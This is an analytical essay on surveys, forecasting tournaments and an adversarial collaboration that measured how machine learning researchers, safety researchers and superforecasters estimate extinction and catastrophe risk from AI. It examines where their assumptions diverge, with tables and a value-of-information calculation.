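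AI Impacts asked people to put a number on the risk of extinction, which some of them might never have raised themselves. The London team asked what worried people without prompting them, which makes its survey more useful for finding assumptions. Karanam concludes that researchers tended to treat today's AI as a normal technology and to worry about who uses it and how. One respondent feared "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations", and specifically not a superintelligent AI that had gone rogue. In most of the common answers, the danger comes from people, whereas many arguments for catastrophe start from a system that pursues its own goals. We can't tell from an open question about worries whether the respondents had considered that idea and rejected it or had never thought about it.

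### What machine learning researchers think worried people get wrong

AI Impacts has also asked authors how much people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of the 671 who answered in 2023, 11 percent said "almost entirely", 44 percent said "to a large extent", and 17 percent said "not much" or "hardly at all". The question does not specify whose concerns it means. Grace (2017) pointed out in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?* that it covers both technical arguments by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and reporters' fears of killer robots. An author could attribute the reporters' fears to misunderstanding without thinking the same of Russell's arguments.

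In the 2016 survey, 74 researchers also described what they thought were the most important misunderstandings. Grace sorted the answers into categories and decided that several of them expressed one view, which was roughly that AI looks impressive in a few examples, but those examples are a large share of what it can do. On this view, AI needs a precisely specified problem and often fails on slight variations, and nobody knows how to make it general, so human-level AI must be very far away. Grace deferred to the researchers and tentatively concluded that general AI was probably further off than she had thought. Their description of AI was reasonable in 2016 but is no longer accurate.

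Grace also suspected that the researchers had misdiagnosed the disagreement. She had the impression that they often assume nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen. A safety researcher might expect dangerous AI in 40 years and think that preparing for it will take 40 years. A machine learning researcher who would only worry about something five years away would hear this concern and assume that the safety researcher expects dangerous AI in five years. They would then explain how limited current systems are, even though the two may agree about the date.

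If Grace is right, this is a good candidate for an assumption specific to machine learning researchers, because it affects their conclusions and people who follow such a rule seldom state it. Her evidence was only an impression, but some of the 2023 answers fit it. AI Impacts showed authors a summary of Russell's argument that a highly capable system will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the respondents, 54 percent called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet only 31 percent thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems, and 30 percent thought it less valuable. Many seem to have regarded it as a serious problem for later, but some may have thought it too hard to make progress on, or that enough people were already working on it. AI Impacts did not ask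 for reasons.

The 2023 survey also asked about two other premises common in arguments that AI will cause catastrophe. The first is that AI will seek power. Conference authors rated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and taking actions to attain power was the only one with a median rating below an even chance. The second is that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of 299 authors, 29 percent thought this argument likely to be broadly correct and 47 percent thought it unlikely. Conference authors therefore disagree widely about both premises, and it would be misleading to treat rejection of the feedback loop as an assumption of the field.

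### Asking about the premises directly

Interviews take longer than surveys but let the interviewer pursue an objection further. In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers, presented each with standard arguments for existential risk, and asked what they thought. Gates also tested which writings about AI risk appealed to machine learning researchers. According to Field, they preferred material that was more technical, less philosophical, and aimed at a machine learning audience, usually by other machine learning researchers.

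One reader objected that the reading test seemed to presuppose that the arguments were correct and that only the framing mattered, and thought it would be better to find out why knowledgeable people had different priorities. Gates replied that the interviews did cover the researchers' reasons, and that the two communities might simply have different goals. For example, someone with selfish aims could rationally work on AI even if the risk were high. Still, this kind of study has a real weakness, because testing which argument persuades people best does not establish whether the argument is sound, and a team that is already sure of the answer may not check.

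Field built a questionnaire from the interviews. He had the language model Claude extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of the transcripts, then rewrote the nine most common as statements that people could rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He emailed 1,090 people. Most had written papers for the NeurIPS conference, but he also included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and the safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16 percent worked in industry.

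For each statement, the table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group. A moral patient is a being whose welfare matters for its own sake.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
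| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
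| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field's main finding is that the answers form two clusters, which he calls worldviews. In the "AI as controllable tool" cluster, people who think AIs will have no goals of their own also tend to think the risks are overstated and we can switch off a misbehaving system, and they tend to want AGI sooner. In the "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expect drives for self-preservation and control to emerge also tend to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Respondents who thought we should build AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who thought we should never build it rated it 1.8.

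Certain beliefs tend to go together, but the correlations don't show that people fall into two camps. Average ratings for most statements are near the middle of the scale, as they would be if opinion were spread fairly evenly between the extremes. Many respondents also combine beliefs from both clusters. Since 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned (78 percent in Field's abstract) and 43 percent agreed that the risks are overstated, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. These beliefs are compatible, because a person can think that a risk deserves attention and that its loudest advocates exaggerate it.

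Safety researchers and academics gave fairly similar ratings to the statements about whether AIs will have their own goals (a gap of about half a point) and whether they will develop drives for self-preservation (about a third of a point), although the names of the clusters suggest larger differences there. The largest gap, 1.7 points, is on whether the risks are overstated, which is a conclusion rather than a premise. Among the premises, the groups differ most on whether we can always turn AIs off (1.64 points), whether AGI is too far away to worry about (1.32) and whether existing methods can produce it (1.17). Many of the academics who worry less may therefore expect self-preserving machines as readily as safety researchers do, but think that people would keep control of them or that such machines are a long way off.

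The statement about AGI being too far away combines an estimate of a date with Grace's suspected rule about when to start worrying, and a low rating could reflect disagreement with either. The statement about existing methods is simpler because it is a factual claim that evidence about AI progress can test. All these comparisons are also sensitive to individual answers, because the safety researchers' averages appear to come from only seven people and the industry averages from 14. If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1 to a statement, the group's average would have risen by more than half a point.

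### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Machine learning researchers and safety researchers can each attribute the other group's views to ignorance. In 2023, more than half of the conference authors said that people's concerns were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with its premises.

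To measure familiarity, Field asked about four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. Only 21 percent of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field's abstract gives this as the share who had "heard of" the concept, but the actual share was higher, because other respondents had heard only the name or knew a little about it. Some 23 percent knew scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. More respondents, 47 percent, knew the alignment problem, the general challenge of getting AI to reliably pursue human values and interests.

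People who knew these concepts were more worried. Only 15 percent of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Among people familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 percent thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41 percent of the others. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (r = −0.23). That correlation accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers, though Field describes the overall relationship as strong.

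Some of this relationship comes from including safety researchers, who know their own field's terms and are worried about AI. If there were seven of them, their average of 1.29 on turning AIs off means that none agreed. If all seven also knew scalable oversight, excluding them would raise the 15 percent figure to a little over 20 percent. That would still be well below 41 percent, so the pattern probably exists among other researchers too, though fewer than 20 people would remain in the group for this question.

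At least two explanations for the pattern don't require ignorance to cause complacency. The first is that worry leads people to study. Someone anxious about AI will probably read about it and come across instrumental convergence, while a colleague who finds the idea of an AI catastrophe silly has no reason to. The AI Impacts survey has the same problem. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9 percent instead of 5, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that they may have thought about it because they were concerned.

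The second explanation is that the concepts depend on premises. Instrumental convergence is a hypothesis about agents that pursue goals, and scalable oversight is a response to systems more capable than their supervisors. People usually learn such terms from writers who believe the problems are real. People who can explain what it means for Mercury to be in retrograde are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, but this doesn't show that astronomers are skeptical because they haven't studied astrology enough. People who can explain radiative forcing, a measure of how factors such as greenhouse gases change the Earth's energy balance, are probably also more worried about climate change, and they are right to be. Because the correlation is the same in both cases, it doesn't show whether the theory behind the vocabulary is sound.

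Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine learning concepts. If a correlation between low concern and unfamiliarity with safety terms suggests that skeptics need to learn more about safety, this one should suggest that worried people need to learn more about machine learning. Field instead attributes it to worried people's interest in future systems rather than existing ones. That explanation is sensible, but skeptics could likewise attribute their unfamiliarity with safety terms to an interest in existing systems.

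Researchers can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In Field's sample, 43 percent had never heard of empirical risk minimization or knew only the name. The term means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data, which is roughly what most people who train neural networks do. Similarly, 51 percent of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs, although 63 percent were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14 percent of the sample were unfamiliar with the concept but accepted something close to its main prediction.

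Whether researchers count as familiar with AI safety also depends on how it is defined. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report another part of the 2019 survey of conference authors. They described AI safety broadly, as work on making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following the operator's intentions. On average, the 524 researchers rated themselves moderately familiar with it, and only 3 percent had never come across it. About 68 percent wanted the field to have a higher priority. Many machine learning researchers thus know and support a kind of safety research that overlaps with their own work, but they often lack the vocabulary of the branch that studies how advanced AI could escape human control.

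Field also tested whether reading the arguments would change people's minds. After rating the nine statements, respondents read one of four short texts, randomly assigned, and then rated the statements again. The first was Russell's summary of why advanced AI might not do what we want. The second was *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, in which the computer scientist Bill Joy warns mainly about other technologies. The third was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of rapid AI progress. The fourth, used as a comparison, was a WIRED article about malicious uses of AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk.

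People became slightly more concerned after reading, but Field could not show that the texts had any effect. He suggests that this resistance reflects robust worldviews, and that people may be defensive or find it hard to update their views. The test may also have been too weak to detect an effect. Each text took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text. Ratings of whether the risks are overstated had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the difference between two groups of 22 would have a standard error of about 0.36 points. Comparing only their final ratings could easily miss an effect smaller than about 0.7 points. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading would be more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect a small change.

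The respondents' written comments give a better indication of why they were skeptical. Field asked what they had found most implausible or problematic in the reading. One complained that it offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another wrote that its author had extrapolated naively from a graph, and that anyone with a scientific mind knows trends cannot predict the future. A third compared the reasoning to that of Ray Kurzweil, who, according to the respondent, expects human-level intelligence once a chip has as many transistors as a brain has neurons. These respondents had just read the argument and rejected it because of the kind of evidence it used, so more reading of the same kind would be unlikely to persuade them.

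Selected comments can't show how common that reaction was. A better version of the shared-reading test would give both groups several hours of the strongest material from each side, check that everyone understood it, and then ask which steps in the arguments they still rejected and what evidence would change their minds.

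## The 2022 tournament between experts and superforecasters

The 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had four months to debate the two sides' cases in writing, whereas Field's respondents spent less than five minutes reading the other side's case.

The tournament's full report lists 80 experts, which leaves 89 superforecasters. Hadshar's write-up of the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute reverses these numbers, but the full report must be right, because Hadshar's own results include answers from 88 superforecasters. The experts included 32 AI experts, 15 specialists in long-run risk, 12 people who worked on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate.

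### Four rounds of forecasts

Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explained the design in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. In the first round, participants made their forecasts without seeing anyone else's. In the second, they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from every field mixed together, and could revise their forecasts. In the third, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last round, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their forecasts throughout, writing more than five million words.

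Participants had to estimate the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. "Extinction" included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Each person also received a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, such as ones about spending on AI. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

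For shorter-term questions, the organisers set money aside to pay participants in 2024 and 2030 according to their accuracy. This would not work for questions about 2100, because most participants will be dead by then. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

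The XPT instead used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting other people's forecasts. On each long-run question, participants gave their own estimate and also guessed what the superforecasters and the experts would say. If you put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and guess that superforecasters will say 1 percent and experts 4 percent, your payment depends on how close those two guesses are to the groups' actual answers, and your own estimate of 5 percent doesn't affect it.

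The idea is that if you expect a group to think carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to think carefully yourself. This depends on choosing the right group. Karger points out that someone predicting the answer of a random person in New York might just say 50 percent. In an earlier experiment, Karger and colleagues divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One got no reward for accuracy, one was paid for being close to the truth, and one was paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. But the experiment used short-run questions whose answers the researchers could check, so it doesn't show that the method works for questions about 2100.

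Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised, but the figures that the institute mainly reports are people's own estimates, for which nobody was paid.

### The estimates for AI

These are the median estimates that Hadshar reports for AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
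| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters'. Their estimate for extinction is eight times as high by 2100 and 37 times as high by 2050. The superforecasters place more than 90 percent of this century's extinction risk after 2050, while the experts place a little under two-thirds of it then, so part of the disagreement is about how soon AI will become dangerous. The figures for 2030 add little, because few people can reliably distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance.

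The table also helps to test a common argument in the tournament, that human extinction is very hard to cause. One team wrote that "killing all but 5,000 humans is incredibly difficult", and another pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. If superforecasters gave this argument much more weight than experts did, they should think an AI catastrophe far less likely to end in extinction. But their extinction estimate for 2100 is 18 percent of their catastrophe estimate, and the experts' is 25 percent. These ratios of medians give only a rough idea of what individuals thought. The argument therefore explains little of the gap between the groups for 2100. It may matter more for 2050, when the ratio is 4 percent for superforecasters and 22 percent for experts.

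### Nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids

Specialists might give higher estimates than superforecasters for every danger. In that case, the gap on AI would tell us little about assumptions specific to AI. The XPT asked about other threats too, so the gaps can be compared. For extinction by 2100, the medians were:

| Cause | Experts on that subject | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
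| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 0.9 |
| Any cause (all experts) | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI, measured in percentage points. But measured as a ratio, nuclear experts disagreed with superforecasters about extinction roughly as much as AI experts did, so most of the gap on AI extinction could have a cause unrelated to AI. One possible cause is that people who already fear a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it.

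AI stands out in the estimates for catastrophe. The AI experts' estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI was nearly six times the superforecasters', whereas for a catastrophe from any cause the experts said 20 percent and the superforecasters 9 percent, a ratio of just over two. Part of the disagreement is therefore probably specific to AI, but the extinction figures, which get most of the attention, are poor evidence of this.

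The two groups nearly agreed on the risk from natural causes, so experts don't simply inflate every small number. Karger suggests they agree there because both can start from the record of past asteroid impacts. No such record exists for extinction from nuclear war or AI, so forecasters have to rely more on their general view of the world. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Karger thinks some people may see the world as fragile and others as resilient. Or some participants may have expected AI to make the other dangers worse, which would have raised their estimates for those too.

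The comparison for pandemics is weaker. The project's funders worried that a discussion might spread dangerous information, so the organisers asked about engineered and natural pathogens only in a survey after the tournament. The superforecasters' estimates for the two kinds of pathogen add up to 1.8 percent for a catastrophe by 2100, close to their estimate for AI, but only 0.012 percent for extinction. They evidently thought AI was much more capable of killing nearly everyone than a disease was. One biology expert who took part gave a higher estimate for biological catastrophes, citing advances in synthetic biology, but couldn't persuade the superforecasters, partly because of the tournament's rules on hazardous information. If other biologists had the same trouble, some of the gap between their estimates and the superforecasters' came from facts the biologists weren't allowed to share.

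The experts' median estimate for extinction from any cause was 6 percent. Only 32 of the 80 experts were AI specialists, so some of the others must also have thought extinction fairly likely, unless many of them left the question blank. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they imagined starting from nothing with $50 billion, and only in the survey after the tournament. They may have thought that AI risk was smaller than the experts believed but still underfunded.

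### Where the disagreement about AI lies

The groups were closer on what AI would be able to do. The AI experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. For an AI that had written three *New York Times* bestsellers, the experts' date was 2038 and the superforecasters' was 2050. For "advanced AI", which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, the experts' date was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060.

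Karger's team also compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried, and found few large differences in their short-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the questions that have since come due. The doubtful assumption, whichever group holds it, is therefore unlikely to be about the next few years of AI progress.

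The two groups disagreed much more about economic growth than about extinction. AI experts gave a 25 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2 to 3 percent. With the superforecasters at 2.5 percent, the odds differ by a factor of 13. The question doesn't mention harm, so someone who expected AI to make everybody rich could give it a high probability.

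The superforecasters seem to have expected capable AI without an economic transformation. They thought advanced AI was as likely as not to exist by 2060, but in the survey after the tournament they gave only a 13 percent chance that by 2070 there would be AI able to cheaply replace human labour or change the world as profoundly. Karger suggests they may have expected gradual, regulated adoption. One team's summary includes the opposite view, that AI could contribute enough to AI research to cause a feedback loop and "much faster economic and technological growth".

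The groups may therefore well differ in how quickly they assume new abilities will turn into economic power. It isn't obvious which side has the burden of proof. World output has never grown by 15 percent in a year, which favours the superforecasters if AI resembles earlier technologies. But earlier technologies could not do the research needed to improve themselves, and the two sides disagree about whether that difference matters.

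The survey after the tournament also collected conditional forecasts. In this table, "AGI" means AI that can cheaply replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation, and "rapid growth" means a year in which world output is more than 15 percent above its previous peak. The last column divides the experts' odds by the superforecasters'. Seventy-eight superforecasters answered, but only about 23 AI experts did.

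| Supposing | Extinction by | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2100 | 2% | 0.225% | 9.0 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 6% | 1% | 6.3 |
| Rapid growth by 2070 | 2100 | 3% | 1% | 3.1 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2200 | 7% | 3% | 2.4 |
| Rapid growth by 2070 | 2200 | 5% | 3% | 1.7 |

The first row differs from the main results because it includes only people who answered the later survey. When the superforecasters in this group supposed that AGI arrives by 2070, their estimate for 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent. That was still a sixth of the experts' estimate, so disagreement about whether AGI will arrive by 2070 can't explain the whole gap. The gap is smaller when both groups suppose rapid growth, which fits the growth forecasts. It is smallest for estimates that run to 2200, but nobody gave an estimate for 2200 without a supposition, so we can't tell how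 much of the narrowing comes from the later date alone.

These conditional forecasts have a serious flaw. The tournament had a question about extinction caused by AI. The later survey question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about "the probability of human extinction" assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070, and it didn't name a cause. In the tournament, superforecasters had put the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1 percent, and experts had put it at 6 percent, the same figures that each group later gave when assuming AGI. If people took the later question literally, imagining AGI may not have changed their forecasts at all. Many of them probably did have AI in mind, since the question had just mentioned it, but the fourfold rise is much less certain than it looks. The growth forecasts don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of where the groups disagree.

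### How little persuasion there was

Before any discussion, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 6 percent, and superforecasters put it at 0.5 percent. By the end, the experts had lowered their estimate to 3 percent and the superforecasters had lowered theirs to 0.38 percent, moving slightly away from the experts' position. The gap in percentage points halved, but the experts' estimate was still eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start.

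Even the experts' change of mind may not have come from the debate. Karger mentions that news of growing attention to AI safety may have reassured them. Many experts also dropped out early. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives dropout rates of 51 percent for experts and 19 percent for superforecasters. Karger called this a big problem for measuring changes in belief, though he thought the people who left would not have changed their views much anyway.

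Karger and colleagues argue that participants' failure to persuade each other would be puzzling if they had been using Bayes' rule to weigh the evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will be able to embarrass them if they are wrong. As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones. That pattern also fits a sincere belief that AI will be fairly safe for some years and then very dangerous. Superforecasters could also have the same bias, since they have no more reason than anyone else to fear embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100.

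Some of the arguments made no progress because the two sides disagreed about what counts as evidence. Karger remembers experts who based their forecasts on *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risks to humanity. Superforecasters would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Experts may have seen Ord's estimates as the summary of a long argument worth taking seriously, but a superforecaster who wanted a track record or a base rate would have found neither.

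The background material for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were 5 percent. One reader of Hadshar's post suspected that this kept the experts' estimates close to 5 percent. A participant who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22 percent suspected instead that people took Ord's 10 percent as the most extreme respectable view and didn't want to go above it.

### Whether the best predictors were more accurate

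Participants with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent for superforecasters and 0.24 percent for AI experts. This would support the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting forecasts are also good at predicting events.

There are good reasons to doubt that skill at predicting other people's forecasts shows who is right about AI. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts together. The two groups were equally good at predicting experts. People may also assume that others think as they do, in which case those with low estimates would predict the superforecasters better than those with high estimates, whichever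 of them were right about AI. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts. The top fifth by score also included only five AI experts.

### Complaints from participants

Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, thought the format spread the debate over too many questions. The tournament had 59, and the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman abilities. In passages quoted under Hadshar's post, McCluskey adds that it was hard to get the superforecasters who suspected hype to look closely enough to see why someone might disagree.

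McCluskey's main success was with a person who couldn't see how an AI would ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about cause and effect, and the person came to think the problem might be solvable. The person probably had similar doubts about other things that they never got around to describing. This suggests that people could change their minds once someone found their particular objection, but that the format didn't allow enough time to find it.

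The blogger Scott Alexander objected that many participants had never encountered the arguments for AI extinction before. This might have included some of the AI experts, such as any who built robot arms. Alexander doubted that even a smart person could understand the subject after a couple of months of discussing it alongside a dozen other questions. If lack of exposure was the main problem, though, hearing more should have made superforecasters at least a little more worried, and instead their median estimate went down. Alexander also reported that the institute went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and that most did not want to change their answers.

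Another participant made the opposite complaint, that most of the worried side had only a shallow understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with the best critics of their own view. The complaints could both be true, in which case the tournament would have measured the disagreement between two groups that each understood only part of the subject.

Some participants did not try very hard. One, whom the organisers apparently counted as a superforecaster, said that only about a third of their team joined the discussion, and that one teammate believed humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another recalled a forecaster who estimated that fewer than 100 people would live in the future. Others blamed the website. One described their team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten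 their own reasoning.

Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, agreed that their quality varied and that some sounded like "two 10-year-olds arguing". He replied that critics can always say participants should have spent longer on a question, and that this tournament had engaged experts and superforecasters more than earlier studies of the subject. He also said he would ask fewer questions next time and give the debates more structure. The institute ran the 2023 debate, on AI alone, partly to see whether the two sides would still disagree once they properly understood each other's arguments.

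## The 2023 debate: which events would settle the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people eight weeks to work through each other's arguments about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show that they can describe each other's views fairly and then agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

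The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had given well-reasoned forecasts in the XPT. The organisers recruited the eleven concerned participants mainly through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community. Because the organisers picked both sides for their views, the debate can't show how far apart the wider groups are.

Before the debate began, the organisers asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. The concerned participants had no equivalent program on the arguments for skepticism. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The debate was therefore a better test of whether learning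 more would change the skeptics' minds than of whether it would change the concerned participants' minds.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes together, usually with a moderator. The rest of the argument took place on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when people became combative.

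Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before the end of 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe from AI would be by 2100 if the event happened.

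### How far each side moved

The median skeptic's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The two sides' odds differed by a factor of 333 at the start and about 208 at the end.

Much of that small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and these three might have changed their minds without meeting a skeptic. Of the other three, one had found that early humans' effect on related species was less harmful than the participant had thought, one now gave more weight to AI takeovers that leave people alive, and one gave no reason.

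Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, one only corrected a typo, and one made no change. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent, so as a group they did not clearly move towards the other side. One skeptic raised their estimate tenfold, to 0.00001 percent, after noticing an inconsistency. They thought there was about an even chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. But a forecast should already account for what the forecaster expects to learn, so their original estimate was too low.

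The medians also don't show how much people on the same side disagreed. The skeptics' final estimates ranged from 0.0001 to 2 percent, a factor of 20,000, which is far more than the ratio between the two sides' medians. The lowest final estimate among the concerned participants was 2.4 percent, so that person nearly agreed with the most worried skeptic.

Adversarial collaborations often end with little agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said neither had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies with their opponents, whereas people in the AI debate relied mostly on arguments and the news.

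### Whether they understood each other

If the two sides had failed to agree because they misunderstood each other, they should have been bad at stating each other's case. After the debate, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Both sides wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Both also wrote, on behalf of the concerned side, that progress is fast, that controlling advanced AI is a hard technical problem, and that competition may make developers careless. One skeptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, got into character with "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding". (All participants' names here are aliases.)

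Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. Each side's lists of its own arguments and the other side's support this, but they also show some gaps. As Rosenberg and colleagues group the arguments, the concerned side's own list begins with the claim that humanity's survival would require many things to go right, which has no match in the skeptics' summary of that side. The skeptics' own list includes the claims that 2100 is too soon and that there is little evidence AIs will want to harm people, and neither has a clear match in the concerned side's summary. People may have known these arguments and left them out because they had room for only three. But the debate was meant to find premises that one side relies on and the other doesn't think to mention.

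The test was also fairly easy. Rosenberg and colleagues judged for themselves whether the summaries matched, and didn't ask participants whether their opponents had described them correctly. A harder test would mix real arguments with opponents' imitations and ask people to identify which came from their own side. Some participants complained that the other group misunderstood them. Three of the eleven concerned participants said they were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with the skeptics, and one skeptic was dissatisfied with the concerned side.

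### How to measure a crux

A question is a good crux if some answer would change your mind and that answer is reasonably likely. A war between great powers might double your estimate of the risk of catastrophe, but if you are almost sure there won't be one, you can't expect to learn much by waiting to see. The value of information (VOI) therefore weights each possible change of mind by its probability.

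The person from the first section puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and the chance of some event at 20 percent. If the event happens, their estimate of catastrophe falls to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, their estimate rises to 29.7 percent. The organisers asked for the first three numbers and calculated the last from them. A few answers were inconsistent, which made this calculation impossible. For example, if an event has a 50 percent chance of happening and catastrophe has a 60 percent chance after it, the overall chance of catastrophe must be at least 30 percent, so a forecaster can't also put it at 20 percent. The organisers dropped 13 inconsistent forecasts, about 2 percent of the total.

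Rosenberg and colleagues base VOI on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. A perfect forecast scores zero and worse ones score below it. Suppose someone replaces an old estimate q with a new estimate p. If p is right, their log score will improve on average by:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

VOI is the average of this improvement over the two possible answers:

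VOI = P(event) × D(estimate if it happens, current estimate) + P(no event) × D(estimate if it doesn't, current estimate)

In the example, with base-10 logarithms, the fall from 25 to 6.2 percent is worth 0.0536 and the rise to 29.7 percent is worth 0.0025. The VOI is therefore 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127.

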